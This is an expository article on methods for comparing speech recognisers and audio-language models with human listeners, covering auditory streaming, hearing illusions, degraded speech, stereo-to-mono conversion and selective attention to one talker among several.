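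In *The Psychometrics of Automatic Speech Recognition*, Weerts, Rosen and colleagues (2021) ran older recognisers through other standard hearing tests. All the systems differed markedly from people in some experiments, including in how they used the periodicity of speech, the regular repetition that gives a voice its pitch. The more accurate systems tended to be more human-like. The researchers released their tests as an open-source toolbox that others can extend with new recognisers and measures, so a tester could use it to run the three-part comparison on current models.

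## Testing how a model groups and completes sounds

A speech model may receive enough glimpses of a talker to recognise the words and still fail on the full mixture. One possible cause is faulty grouping, in which the model joins sounds from different sources or splits the sounds of one source. These errors can be hard to detect with speech, because a model can use common word sequences to repair a badly grouped sentence. Hearing researchers therefore often test grouping with plain tones, which contain no words to help the listener guess.

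### One stream or two

In the standard experiment, a low tone A and a high tone B repeat in the pattern ABA–ABA–, where the dash is a short silence. If the tones are close in frequency and the sequence is slow, listeners hear one stream with a galloping rhythm. If the tones are far apart in frequency and the sequence is fast, they hear two streams, each with a steady beat, and the A tones repeat twice as fast as the B tones.

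Leon van Noorden mapped these effects in 1975 on a graph of frequency gap against speed. *Auditory streaming emerges from fast excitation and slow delayed inhibition* (Ferrario and Rankin, 2020) describes the two boundaries on this graph. Listeners hear one stream when the frequency gap is below the fission boundary, and two when it is above the coherence boundary. In the ambiguous zone between the boundaries, listeners can hear either one stream or two, and their perception switches every 2 to 15 seconds.

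When tones are played faster, a smaller pitch gap is enough to split them into two streams. Dowling (1973), in *The Perception of Interleaved Melodies*, cites an experiment with ten tones per second, in which the sequence split at a gap of just under 3 semitones. (A semitone is a twelfth of an octave, or about 6% in frequency.) At many settings, listeners hear one stream at first and become more likely to hear two as the sequence continues.

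The obvious way to find out what listeners hear is to ask them. *Auditory scene analysis in music* (Siedenburg, Hake and colleagues, 2026) calls this an appearance task because, unlike a performance task, it has no right answer. The paper cites evidence that what the experiment seems to expect does not bias people's reports of streams.

An audio-language model's report is much harder to trust. Descriptions of this experiment have been in print for fifty years, and web pages such as the University of Oldenburg's *Galloping Rhythm* explain what people hear at different settings. A model that recognises the pattern, the gap and the speed could give the textbook answer, and might even reproduce van Noorden's boundaries, without grouping the tones.

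To check for this, a tester can describe each sequence in words and ask the same question without any sound. If the model's answers match those it gives to the recordings, they are not evidence of grouping. A model that outputs "one" on some runs and "two" on others isn't necessarily switching as people do, because a language model's output is often partly random. A plain recogniser can't answer the question.

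### Tasks that depend on grouping

A better test gives the model a task that grouping makes easier or harder. People find it difficult to judge the timing of sounds in one stream against sounds in another, so they should be worse at noticing a late B tone once the A and B tones have separated into two streams.

*Automaticity and Primacy of Auditory Streaming* (Billig and Carlyon, 2015) tested this with 12 listeners. The ABA pattern repeated every half second for up to 19.5 seconds, with the B tone 4 or 8 semitones above the A tone. Occasionally the B tone came 50 milliseconds late, and listeners pressed a key when they noticed. They missed more late tones when the tones were farther apart in pitch and when the sequence had been playing for longer, the same conditions that make people hear two streams.

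The wider frequency gap could have caused these misses without any streaming, because people are worse at judging the silence between two tones of different frequencies even when they hear just one pair. To test this, Billig and Carlyon asked listeners to report whether they heard one stream or two while also listening for late tones. Listeners noticed more late tones when they heard one stream, even after the researchers accounted for the frequency gap and the position in the sequence. This suggests that grouping itself affects performance.

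A tester can't rely on a model's reports in this way, but can use two controls. One is a single ABA group with the same wide gap, which is too short for streams to build up. The other is a long sequence with a gap of only one semitone, which shows whether the model gets worse with longer recordings. If the model detects late tones in both controls but misses them in a long sequence with a wide gap, grouping is a plausible explanation. A delay of 50 milliseconds spans five columns of Whisper's spectrogram, so the delay is present in the model's input.

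The long sequence should have no breaks. In a reply to another researcher, *Re: Streaming and temporal accuracy*, van Noorden (2005) explains that the tones had to continue without interruption to produce a strong loss of timing accuracy.

Spielmann, Schröger and colleagues (2013), in *Using a staircase procedure for the objective measurement of auditory stream integration*, used an adaptive procedure to find the frequency gap at which people could no longer tell an even rhythm from an uneven one. For the 19 adults whose results they analysed, this gap was larger when the tones came more slowly, as van Noorden's boundaries predict. It also agreed fairly well with the gap at which the same people said they could hear only two streams.

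Their other task, noticing one louder low tone among high tones of random loudness, was supposed to be easier if listeners heard two streams. If listeners needed to hear two streams, slowing the sequence should have made the task harder, but it did not. Spielmann and colleagues suspect that people picked up the regular beat and listened to every third tone, so in a follow-up experiment they shifted the timing of each tone at random to make this strategy harder. A model might use the same shortcut, because regularly spaced tones fall at regular positions in its input.

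Interleaved melodies also become easier to recognize as their pitch ranges separate. The notes of two tunes alternate, so a listener has to ignore every second note to hear either one. Dowling played pairs of familiar tunes, such as "Frère Jacques" and "Happy Birthday", to six listeners at eight notes per second. The pitch ranges overlapped completely at first, and Dowling then raised one tune a semitone at a time. Three quarters of the identifications came only after the ranges had stopped overlapping, typically when they were about a semitone apart.

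Familiar tunes are risky for testing a model because it may recognise "Happy Birthday" from a few notes or guess a popular title. In another experiment, Dowling used new five-note melodies. Twelve students heard a melody alone, then heard either the same melody or a different one interleaved with other notes. Their scores correspond to about 59% correct in a two-choice test when both sets of notes started at the same pitch, and 69% when the other notes started 6 or 12 semitones higher. In an earlier experiment without the extra notes, listeners' scores corresponded to 97%. A wide pitch gap therefore helps people but does not remove all the interference.

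Knowing the target also helps. Dowling's listeners could pick out a familiar tune from overlapping notes if they knew which tune to listen for. Bey and McAdams (2002), in *Schema-based processing in auditory scene analysis*, studied this effect with unfamiliar six-note melodies. Siedenburg and colleagues report that listeners in those experiments did much better when they heard the melody before the mixture than after it, even if the first version was at a different pitch. The order of presentation therefore needs to be the same in every condition, so that the tester doesn't confuse the effect of knowledge with the effect of the gap.

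*Enhanced auditory disembedding in an interleaved melody recognition test* describes a test that would suit an audio-language model. Listeners hear a six-note melody and then a 12-note sequence, which contains the melody in half of the trials and an altered version in the other half. A model that always answers "yes" scores 50%. To adapt the test, the tester can shift only the distracting notes up or down in pitch, so that the target stays the same at every pitch gap.

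The timing and melody tasks are most informative when used together. The scores below are invented. Both tasks have two possible answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Frequency gap | Model E, timing | Model E, melody | Model F, timing | Model F, melody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 semitone | 91% | 57% | 90% | 58% |
| 6 semitones | 78% | 71% | 77% | 57% |
| 12 semitones | 65% | 84% | 64% | 59% |

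As the frequency gap between tones widens, Model E gets worse at timing and better at melodies, as people do. A general difficulty with widely spaced tones would lower both scores, so Model E is more likely grouping the tones by frequency. Model F's timing accuracy falls just as much, but it doesn't improve on melodies. It may be bad at comparing times across distant frequencies.

Failure on both tasks at every gap would be weak evidence about how a model handles speech. A model trained mainly on speech may group voices well but never have learned to describe tone sequences. The tester should first check that the model can detect a late tone in a single-pitch sequence and recognise a melody with no distracting notes.

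### Sounds that seem to continue through noise

If a short burst of noise replaces part of a steady tone, people often hear the tone continue through the noise, an effect called the continuity illusion. If silence replaces the same part, they hear the gap. Siedenburg and colleagues give the example of a saxophone solo that seems to carry on behind a loud drum accent.

Phonemic restoration is the equivalent for speech. If a cough replaces the middle "s" in "glasses", a listener may hear the whole word with a cough in the background. The noise must be able to hide the missing sound, so that the listener has no evidence that it stopped. Bronkhorst's estimates for meaningful and nonsense words suggest that knowledge of the language contributes a lot.

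A correct transcript does not show that a model restored the sound. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2021) reports that people transcribed partly covered speech better than the recognisers it tested, and attributes this to restoration. But when the "s" in "glasses" is covered, a person or a recogniser can also infer the word from the rest of the sentence. People can do this even when silence replaces the "s", though they still notice that something is missing.

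A better test measures whether the listener can tell a covered sound from a missing one. It needs three versions of each word:

1. **Covered:** noise plays over the complete word.
2. **Replaced:** the same noise plays, but the speech sound beneath it is gone.
3. **Silent:** the speech sound is gone and nothing replaces it.

The listener says whether the speech sound is present. A listener who restores a missing sound will often say "yes" to both the covered and replaced versions but "no" to the silent one. A model that says "yes" to all three may be answering from the spelling of the word. The tester should repeat the test with nonsense words and with plain tones. If the effect appears only in real words, the model's knowledge of language probably causes it.

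When the noise is much stronger than the speech, the covered and replaced versions are almost identical in the model's spectrogram, so a model could confuse them without restoring anything. Testing several noise levels shows where the model begins to confuse them. If it still outputs "yes" for the replaced version when the noise is too weak to hide the sound, it is probably guessing.

### The Auditory Illusion Benchmark

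The *Auditory Illusion Benchmark for Large Audio Language Models* (September 2026) covers ten illusions, including the continuity illusion and phonemic restoration. It has 10,385 recordings that produce an illusion and 4,444 matched controls. Each question offers two or three answers. For example, a question may ask whether a word sounds complete or incomplete.

Its developers class three of the ten illusions as acoustic, meaning they arise from the sound itself or from basic processing in the ear. One is the missing fundamental, in which people hear the pitch of a note even though its lowest frequency is absent. The other seven illusions also depend on knowledge or expectation. They include continuity, restoration and the speech-to-song illusion, in which a repeated phrase starts to sound sung.

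The human answers came from the 20 listeners with absolute pitch, who took the test online. The developers combined their answers by majority vote and kept only the recordings that produced the intended illusion. The human score is therefore perfect by definition, and a single listener might well score lower. Absolute pitch may also affect more than naming notes, since the interleaved-melody study found that people who have it did better at picking out a melody.

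The benchmark's index is a subtraction:

index = share of answers that match most people − share that match the physical signal

The index runs from −1 for a model that never gives the human answer to +1 for one that always does. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, gave the human answer to 26.1% of the acoustic illusions and the physical answer to 73.9%, for an index of −0.478. On the knowledge-based illusions, it gave the human answer to 70.7% and the physical answer to 32.2%, for an index of +0.385. This second index is approximate because the two percentages add up to slightly more than 100%, which should be impossible. Kimi-Audio-Instruct and Fun-Audio-Chat also had negative indices on the acoustic illusions and positive ones on the knowledge-based illusions.

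The developers suggest that these models follow the signal when the illusion is acoustic but are influenced by what they have learned about language and music. That is plausible, but the index can't establish it, because a model can get a high index without using the audio. Always giving the illusory answer produces an average of 0.799, compared with 0.455 for the highest-scoring real model, Audio Flamingo 3.

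The controls are meant to expose such habits, and they do for the acoustic illusions, where always giving the illusory answer gets only 11% of the controls right. But for the knowledge-based illusions, the same strategy gets 60.7% of the controls right, while Gemini gets 53.5%. Gemini therefore does worse than that strategy on both the knowledge-based illusions and their controls, and its human-like score on these illusions may come partly from a preference for certain answers.

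The acoustic controls also have a weakness. Their questions have two possible answers, so a model that always gave the physical answer would get about 89% of them right and appear highly faithful to the signal. Kimi-Audio-Instruct gave the physical answer to 87.6% of the acoustic illusions. If it had given that answer equally often for the controls, regardless of the sound, it would have got about 79% of them right, and it actually got 78%. The same calculation for Gemini predicts 69%, but it scored 74%, which is slightly stronger evidence that its answers depended on the sound. These estimates assume that each model had the same preference for all three acoustic illusions.

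The wording of the question can affect the results more than the choice of model. When the developers reworded the prompts for Qwen2-Audio-Instruct, its average index fell from −0.297 to −0.896. It then answered every acoustic illusion and every acoustic control correctly, which it could not have done by always giving the same answer. But its accuracy on the knowledge-based controls fell from 64% to 38%. The developers reworded the prompts for only three models, not including Gemini, so Gemini's reversal might depend on the wording.

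The benchmark doesn't give separate scores for continuity or restoration, and its averages appear to count every recording equally. Speech-to-song has 2,304 illusion recordings, compared with 1,347 for continuity and restoration together. A model could therefore score well on the knowledge-based illusions without completing interrupted sounds. Anyone reusing the recordings should score each illusion separately, choose controls for which each answer is correct equally often, and try several wordings of the question.

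### Damaged speech that people still understand

People can understand damaged speech, and testing a model on the same damage shows whether it depends on the same parts of the signal. *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition* (Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel, 2022) applied this test to DeepSpeech, Silero, Fairseq-S2T and wav2vec 2.0. All four recognisers were trained on LibriSpeech audiobooks and recognised about 80% of the words in undamaged speech. The paper compared the shapes of their score curves with those from earlier experiments on people.

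| Change to the speech | People | The four recognisers |
|---|---|---|
| Cut into short pieces, each played backwards | Understand it fully with pieces of 5–50 ms, and partly beyond 100 ms | Similar curve |
| Sped up or slowed down | Cope up to a factor of 3 or 4, and find fast speech harder than slow | Similar curve |
| Parts replaced by noise or silence | Scores fall and recover as the length of the interruptions changes | Different curves, with wav2vec 2.0 closest to people |
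| Sped up, with silences inserted | Recover much of what they lost | Get steadily worse |

The similarities are weaker evidence than they look. Adolfi and colleagues point out that two very different systems may produce the same curve because of where speech carries its information. For example, a spectrogram keeps little detail about the order of events inside each 25-millisecond window, so reversing much shorter pieces of speech hardly changes it. A recogniser that uses a spectrogram therefore needs no human-like ability to cope with the reversal. Wav2vec 2.0 takes in the sound wave directly, so its tolerance of reversal must come from what it learned.

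The last row concerns speech played at about three times its normal speed, which is very hard for people to understand. Cutting the speech into short pieces and inserting silences between them until the sentence regains its original length helps people understand much more of it. If the silences are longer than that, people's scores fall again. None of the four recognisers improved at any setting the researchers tried.

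One explanation is that the silences restore the normal rhythm of syllables, which the brain may use to divide speech into units. Another is that the brain processes short and long stretches of speech at the same time and can rely on the longer ones when the shorter ones are distorted. Adolfi and colleagues argue that recognisers lack such mechanisms and would need a different design, not just more training or a larger network.

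Their experiment does not test that claim. All four recognisers were trained on the same kind of clean read speech, so they may all have failed because their training included no speech with repeated gaps. Whisper has since been trained on far more varied recordings. Until someone repeats the test on a current model, the result is best treated as applying only to older ones. Repeating it needs only ordinary sentences and audio-editing software. The similarity for changes of speed already needs qualifying, because the recogniser in *AI-Guided Learning* performed much worse than people on slowed speech.

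*Employing Deep Learning Model to Evaluate Speech Information in Acoustic Simulations* (2023) tested Whisper on speech degraded to simulate hearing through a cochlear implant. An implant stimulates the hearing nerve through a small number of electrodes, so its user receives much less detail about frequency. The researchers divided speech into frequency bands, or channels, and kept only the slow rise and fall of the level in each. They then used these level changes to shape noise, which made the speech sound like a harsh whisper.

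With four channels, Whisper recognised about 25% of the speech in sentences and 10% of single words. With six channels, it recognised more than 90% of the speech in sentences and 60% of single words. Its best scores in quiet were 99% for sentences and 94% for single words. Other results also resembled those of people. For example, preserving changes in level faster than about 30 per second did not further improve recognition in quiet. The researchers tested more than 900 conditions, which they estimate would take each human listener over 2,000 hours.

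In the reruns that matched two published experiments, Whisper's curves had similar shapes to people's, but it scored slightly lower with few channels and in heavy noise. That may be a real weakness, but people in such experiments know that the speech will be distorted and improve quickly with practice, whereas Whisper got neither a warning nor practice. With an audio-language model, a tester could first provide a few distorted sentences with their transcripts, then see whether the model improves on new ones.

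The researchers propose using recognisers in place of people for this kind of work. This makes sense for narrowing down hundreds of settings, as long as people then test the most promising ones. Whisper's scores dropped when the researchers removed very quiet parts of the signal, more than 60 dB below the peak, but there was no direct human result to compare this with. The drop is a reason to run the experiment on people, but it doesn't show that implant users need those sounds. The study also used a 2023 version of Whisper, so the scores may not apply to newer models.

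### Reducing two ears to one channel

Many human experiments on grouping use both ears, and they become different tests when software reduces the recording to one channel. For example, mixing the two channels of Cherry's two-ear test recreates the much harder version in which both passages came from the same place. In Billig and Carlyon's experiment, the tones went to one ear and bursts of noise to the other, so a model given the mixed version would receive the noise on top of the tones.

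Sometimes the sounds differ mainly in location. In *The effects of rhythm and melody on auditory stream segregation*, Szalardy, Bendixen and colleagues (2014) interleaved two sets of tones that covered the same pitch range but differed in their timing and level at the two ears. Combining the two channels into one removes those differences, so a listener has to rely on any patterns in melody or rhythm. A model's failure on such a file would not show that it groups sounds worse than people do.

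The lack of location cues in one-channel audio matters less for grouping sounds that occur at the same moment. Turgeon, Bregman and Roberts (2005) found that location affected whether listeners fused such sounds only when the sounds went to separate ears. One-channel audio is therefore a fairer test of how a model groups simultaneous sounds than of how it follows a sound over time.

The method of conversion matters as well. Software often averages the two channels. Sound from a talker on the left reaches the right ear slightly later, so averaging adds a delayed copy of the voice to itself. If the delay is τ and the two channels are equally strong, averaging multiplies the strength of each frequency f by

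|cos(πfτ)|

With a delay of 0.5 milliseconds between the ears, averaging the two signals cancels the parts of the voice at 1,000 Hz and 3,000 Hz. A voice from straight ahead reaches both ears at the same time, so it loses nothing. Averaged evenly across all frequencies, the talker on the left becomes 3 dB weaker relative to the one in front, though the exact change depends on which frequencies carry the voice's energy. In real recordings, the head also weakens the sound at the far ear, so the cancellation is incomplete.

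A tester can avoid this distortion by using the recording from only one ear. The report should state which ear, because the head partly shields each ear from sounds on the opposite side. Testing people on that channel and again on the original two-channel recording shows how much they gain from listening with both ears.

A model may accept two-channel files without using both channels, so the tester needs to check. The tester can make a second copy of each recording with left and right swapped, then ask the model which side the talker is on in each copy. If the software averages the channels, the two copies become identical before they reach the model, and the model can't do better than chance.

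## Testing whether a model follows the right talker

Suppose a man and a woman talk at the same time. He says the train leaves at six, she says it leaves at nine, and a tester asks a model when the train leaves. The tester can't mark either answer wrong without first deciding which talker the model should follow. Griffith and colleagues likewise call word recognition with one competing talker an ill-defined task unless the listener gets a cue. The tester therefore has to indicate which talker is the target, and the choice of cue affects what the test measures.

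Even without a cue about which talker to follow, a recogniser can seem to select one. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) describes a recogniser that tends to keep one voice when people in a meeting talk at once, and recovers only about 18% of the other speaker's words. If the tester happened to choose the voice it keeps as the target, the recogniser would seem to be following a cue even though it had received none.

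Other recognisers may transcribe every talker. The *Xiaomi-CocktailASR-1 Technical Report* (Fan, Su and colleagues, 2026) scored a recent recogniser, Qwen3-ASR, against one target talker at a time. On one set of mixtures, its word error rate was 92% with two talkers and 161% with three. If all the talkers say the same number of words, a perfect transcript of everyone would score 100% with two talkers and 200% with three. Much of Qwen3-ASR's error could therefore come from correctly transcribing the other talkers.

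Each talker in that evaluation's mixtures serves as the target in turn. One set of mixtures varies the talkers' levels at random and another varies their starting times, so a model can't succeed by always transcribing the loudest voice or the first one.

### Ways of naming the target

| Cue | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voice sample | A few seconds of the target saying something else | The model may match the recording conditions instead of the voice |
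| Keyword | "The person who said 'Sue'" | A listener who misses the keyword loses the target |
| Location | "The talker on the left" | The model needs two channels |
| Sex | "The woman" | The test can't use two talkers of the same sex |
| Topic | "The person describing a holiday" | The model can choose by the words alone |
| Order | "The person who spoke first" | The cue fails if both start together |

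A voice sample suits the widest range of tests, because it works for any two talkers and needs no description of them. The sample should contain different words from the mixture and preferably come from a different recording. Otherwise the model could match microphone hiss or room echo instead of the voice. To discourage this, Griffith and colleagues filtered either the sample or the target speech in half of their training examples.

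A listener cued by a keyword doesn't know which voice to follow until the word arrives. In Kidd and colleagues' experiment, a listener who missed the name "Sue" could only guess which sentence to follow. The tester should therefore measure separately how often a model can report the keyword. If the aim is to test selection and not the ability to hear one short word, it also helps to place the keyword where the other talkers are quiet.

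Location is a weaker cue in some directions than in others. Griffith and colleagues found that people and networks gained much more from moving competing talkers sideways than up or down. They also needed a much wider separation between talkers to get the same benefit when the target was far to one side than when it was straight ahead. A single score for "the talker on the left" would hide these differences.

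Naming the target talker by sex is simple in a text prompt, but it limits the test to the easy case where the talkers differ in sex. Kidd and colleagues' listeners found it much easier to follow a woman when the competing talkers were men than when they were other women, so a model that can follow a woman in the presence of a competing man may still fail when both talkers are women.

A different problem with a topic cue is that a language model should be good at separating passages by their meaning, as Cherry's listeners could even when both passages were in the same voice. Questions can also reveal the topic by accident. If only one person in a meeting mentioned dog parks, a model can answer "Which city did this speaker give as an example of good dog parks?" without knowing who the speaker is.

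### Following a voice from a sample

Griffith and colleagues played listeners two seconds of speech from a target talker, then a two-second mixture in which the target said something else. The listeners had to report the word the target said in the middle of the mixture. In the paper's example, the target says "tomorrow" and the competing talker says "better", so answering "better" would be a source confusion.

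The networks did the same task in four steps. A simulation of the inner ear first split the sound at each ear into 40 frequency bands. The network then processed the voice sample and averaged each feature's response over time. Next, it converted each average into a gain, a number by which to multiply that feature. Finally, it applied these gains to the mixture at each stage of processing. The formula for the gain is

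g = θ₁ + (1 − θ₁) / (1 + exp(−θ₂(m − θ₃)))

where m is the feature's average response to the sample, and training sets the three values of θ at each stage.

Suppose θ₁ is 0.2, θ₂ is 10 and θ₃ is 0.5. A feature with a strong average response of 0.9 gets a gain of 0.99 and passes almost unchanged. A feature with a weak response of 0.1 gets a gain of 0.21 and loses most of its strength. The network then normalises the result, so the features in the sample end up stronger relative to the rest. But if the competing voice has features that responded at 0.8 to the sample, those features get a gain of 0.96, and the network removes almost none of that voice.

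The researchers trained the ten networks on nearly four million mixtures, with identifying the correct word as the only goal. They then compared the networks with 195 people who listened online, with the same sound in both ears, at SNRs from −9 to +3 dB and with no competing sound. The networks came close to human accuracy across these levels, including with a single competing talker. Like the human listeners, they did better when the competing talker was of a different sex from the target talker or spoke Mandarin.

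The networks also made errors similar to people's. People seldom reported the competing talker's word, but they did so more often at lower SNRs and when both talkers were the same sex. The networks showed both effects but made slightly fewer of these confusions overall.

Another experiment, with 90 people, tested how harmonicity affects speech recognition. The researchers resynthesised speech as ordinary voices, as inharmonic voices, whose frequencies were no longer whole multiples of a fundamental, and as whispers. Listeners recognised all three about equally well when only one person spoke. When a second person spoke in the same manner at an equal level, both the listeners and the networks did somewhat worse with the inharmonic voices and much worse with the whispers. This fits the idea that harmonic structure matters mainly for keeping voices apart, since removing it had little effect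 on how well people recognised a single voice.

The networks failed in the same conditions as people and at about the same rate, even though they had no lapses of attention and were trained to use the sample as well as they could. This suggests that human confusions need not come from wandering attention. Griffith and colleagues conclude that some failures are inevitable when two voices share features. In terms of the gain formula, the gains that let the target through also let a similar voice through.

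"Inevitable" may be too strong, because the networks had to identify a single word from two seconds of sound, and a different design or a longer sentence might provide more information. The result suggests that confusing two women at −9 dB is a poor reason to call a model defective if people do the same with the same recording, whereas confusing a man with a woman at +3 dB is much harder to excuse.

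A general audio-language model might not fail in this human-like way. Griffith and colleagues also trained a network that received the sample and the mixture as separate inputs, with no built-in gains. Across 200 experimental conditions, its scores typically differed from people's by about 16 percentage points, compared with 7 for the main networks. The researchers think a large enough network with enough data could learn to manage without built-in gains. Testing is needed to find out whether current audio-language models have learned this.

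### The selectivity gap

Kankanala, Chandra and Ganapathy (2025), in *Benchmarking Humans and Machines on Complex Multilingual Speech Understanding Tasks*, tested selection over much longer stretches of speech. They recorded stories of about three minutes in Indian English, Hindi and Kannada, then mixed a man's story with a woman's at equal levels. Forty listeners, half native Hindi speakers and half native Kannada speakers, heard the mixture in both ears. Each had to attend to the man or the woman, then answer 20 multiple-choice questions, ten about each story. Six models received the same kind of mixture, instruction and questions.

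The selectivity gap is the accuracy on the attended story minus the accuracy on the unattended one. For Hindi, four of the results were:

| Listener or model | Attended | Unattended | Selectivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.0% | 59.0% | 32.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% | 82.5% | 14.5 points |
| GPT-4o Audio | 83.5% | 82.0% | 1.5 points |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 34.5% | 31.5% | 3.0 points |

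People lost far more of the story they were ignoring than the models did. Gemini answered more questions than people did about both that story and the one it was supposed to follow. Each Hindi percentage for the models covers 200 questions, so GPT-4o Audio's gap is three questions and could easily be chance. Gemini's gap is 29 questions, which suggests that the instruction, or something associated with it, affected its answers.

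A model can follow its instructions and still have a small gap. It was told to focus on one speaker but was then asked about both. A correct answer about the woman's story shows that the model had access to her words, but not that it would have used them to answer a question about the man's. A system that remembered both stories perfectly and never confused them would have a gap of zero.

The gap is meaningful only alongside the two scores it comes from, because a system that understood nothing would also have a gap of zero. The questions had four options, so guessing gives 25%, and Audio Flamingo 3 was not far above that in Hindi. In Kannada it scored 22.0% and 20.5%, which don't show whether it followed the right talker.

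The human gap also needs careful interpretation. Cherry's listeners could not report a single word from the ignored ear, but Kankanala and colleagues' listeners correctly answered 59% of the questions about the ignored Hindi story. In the second study, both voices came from the same place, and the answer options may have reminded listeners of what they had heard or helped them guess. Asking people the questions without playing the audio would show how much guessing contributed.

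The gap also depends on the listeners. In Kannada, people had a gap of 35.8 points, but in English, a second language for all of them, it was only 12.1. Their attended score in English was 72.5%, well below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 87.8%. A developer would need to recruit native English speakers to compare the model with them.

Kankanala and colleagues call the models' access to several voices superhuman, which is a fair description for these recordings. This access would help a program that takes meeting minutes. In a voice assistant, it is harmless only if the second voice doesn't change the response, for example by giving the assistant an instruction. Testing for this requires questions to which the two talkers imply different answers.

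### Answers from the wrong talker

The MUSA benchmark is closer to such a test. *Can Large Audio Language Models Ignore Multilingual Distractors?* (Koo, 2026) paired English target conversations with competing speech in English, Spanish, Korean or Chinese. The competing speech was plausible enough that a model could take an answer from it. Six models, two closed and four with downloadable weights, received the target alone, the mixture at several SNRs, or the output of software that separated the voices.

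Models that did well with the target alone could still do badly with the mixture, and their accuracy fell at very low SNRs. Most of the errors were source confusions, in which the model reported the other talker's words. If the noise had only hidden the target's words, we would expect more errors that matched neither talker.

Separating the voices first reduced the overlap but did not show which talker to follow, and the models often gave confident answers from the wrong voice. This is a general limit of separation, because splitting a recording into two clean tracks does not identify the talker on each track. Noever and McKee found that separation helped a recogniser transcribe overlapping speech. That is compatible with Koo's result, because a transcript can improve even if nobody knows who is speaking.

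To detect source confusion, a tester can sort every response into one of four outcomes:

1. **Target answer:** the response matches what the target said.
2. **Distractor answer:** it matches what the competing talker said.
3. **Other error:** it matches neither.
4. **Abstention:** the model leaves the answer blank or indicates that it can't tell.

The next table shows invented scores for two models that are equally accurate.

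| Outcome | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| Target answer | 60% | 60% |
| Distractor answer | 34% | 6% |
| Other error | 4% | 12% |
| Abstention | 2% | 22% |

Model G gave one of the two talkers' answers in 94% of cases. Of those answers, 64% (60/94) came from the right talker, compared with the 50% expected from choosing a talker at random, so Model G needs a better way to tell the voices apart. Model H gave one of the talkers' answers in only 66% of cases, but 91% of those (60/66) came from the right talker. It might gain more from a closer microphone.

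Some distractor answers are guesses. Suppose each question has four options, two of which match neither talker. Model H chose each of those two options in 6% of cases and the distractor's answer also in 6%, so it shows no sign of source confusion. Model G, by contrast, chose each unrelated option in only 2% of cases and the distractor's answer in 34%.

For transcripts, the tester can score only the few words on which the talkers differ, counting omitted words as abstentions and invented words as other errors. These need separate counts because recognisers fail in both ways. The Greek-English recogniser mostly omits words in overlapping speech, while *Balancing ASR and diarization in end-to-end LLMs for multi-talker speech recognition* (2026) describes one that fills the overlap with repeated small words such as "yes". A response that contains both talkers' answers is also an error if the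 question asked about one of them. It should be noted separately in the results because it shows that the model understood both talkers but did not choose between them.

### A test with conflicting answers

The best material gives the two talkers sentences that differ only in the details. One might say "The clinic's delivery comes on Tuesday at the north gate", and the other "The clinic's delivery comes on Friday at the south gate". The tester plays a sample of one voice and asks which day that person mentioned. The question fits both sentences equally well, and both answers are equally plausible. Matrix sentences would also work.

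Each mixture should appear twice, each time with a sample of a different talker. The mixture stays the same, but the right answer changes, for example from "Tuesday" to "Friday". A model that always reports the louder talker gets half of the questions right, but it never gets both questions about one mixture right. Counting pairs therefore reveals this habit, which the average score doesn't show. A model that picks a talker at random gets both questions right a quarter of the time.

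The tester should also swap the voices, so that each person says each sentence equally often, and play each sentence alone to check that the model understands it. If the model fails mainly when the two days are spoken at the same time, testing it on the glimpses alone will show whether enough of the word was audible.

Finally, some trials should use a sample of someone who is not in the mixture, so that abstention is the only correct response. Fan and colleagues ran a simple version of this with a single talker, and also measured how often each system stayed silent when the target was present. These are their results for recordings from LibriSpeech:

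| System | Silent when the target was absent | Silent when the target was present |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-CocktailASR-1 | 79.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.8% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 0% | 0% |

Gemini has the best result in the first column, but the second shows that it also left out more than a fifth of the recordings it should have transcribed, even though only one person was speaking. Xiaomi's system, which trained on 10,000 hours of examples with the target absent, was much better at telling whether the target was present, though it still transcribed a stranger about one time in five.

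When people take the same test, they need the same permission to abstain as the model.

### Can newer models use the cue?

A model may not be able to use a cue it is given. Fan and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a sample of one person's voice and told it to transcribe only that person. Its word error rates on two sets of two-talker mixtures were 48.4% and 30.7%. Xiaomi's system, which was trained on about 400,000 hours of speech with several talkers, had error rates of 4.1% and 2.9%. Some of Gemini's errors probably come from its tendency to return empty transcripts, which count as a 100% error rate. On English meetings recorded with one distant microphone, the error rate was 53.0% for Gemini and 21.8% for Xiaomi's system.

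In *Multimodal Conversational Context for LLM-Based ASR*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) show that training can affect whether a cue helps a model. They gave the audio-language model Qwen3-Omni overlapping speech from Chinese meetings, with or without an earlier recording of the target talker. The recording raised the character error rate from 29.7% to 33.3% before further training, but lowered it from 30.3% to 24.6% after the model was trained on this task.

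They also included a control that other testers could copy. In some trials, they gave the model a transcript of the earlier speech instead of the sound. A transcript conveys the person's subject and choice of words but not the voice. The trained model's error rate with the transcript was 29.6%, so most of the improvement came from the sound of the earlier speech.

Another way to identify a talker is diarisation, which works out who speaks when. Polok, Cornell and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Spoken LLMs in Multi-Speaker Audio via Diarization Conditioning*, built a model called Dixtral that receives this timing from separate software. For each moment, the software estimates the probability that each person is speaking. Dixtral converts the estimates into four probabilities: silence, the target alone, others alone, and overlap. If the target is speaking with probability 0.9 and one other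 person with probability 0.8, the four values are

- silence: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02
- target alone: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
- other alone: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08
- overlap: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

Polok and colleagues scored transcripts with a version of word error rate that also counts words credited to the wrong speaker as errors. Averaged over several sets of recordings, the error rate was 15.4% for Dixtral and 44.4% for Gemini 3.0 Flash. The comparison favours Dixtral in one respect, because Gemini had to estimate the timing itself.

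The advantage disappeared when the researchers asked what a particular person had said in a meeting. They identified the person to Gemini by speaking order, for example as the third person to start speaking. Gemini answered 55.1% of the questions correctly, and Dixtral answered 54.6% correctly before any training on such questions. Many of the questions mention a topic, which may let a model find the answer without identifying the speaker.

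Timing is a good cue for meetings, where people mostly take turns, but it can't distinguish two people who start and stop together. Both then have an overlap probability near 1 throughout, so the model receives the same timing whichever of them is the target. A diarisation cue would be useless for the delivery sentences above unless one talker started earlier or finished later.

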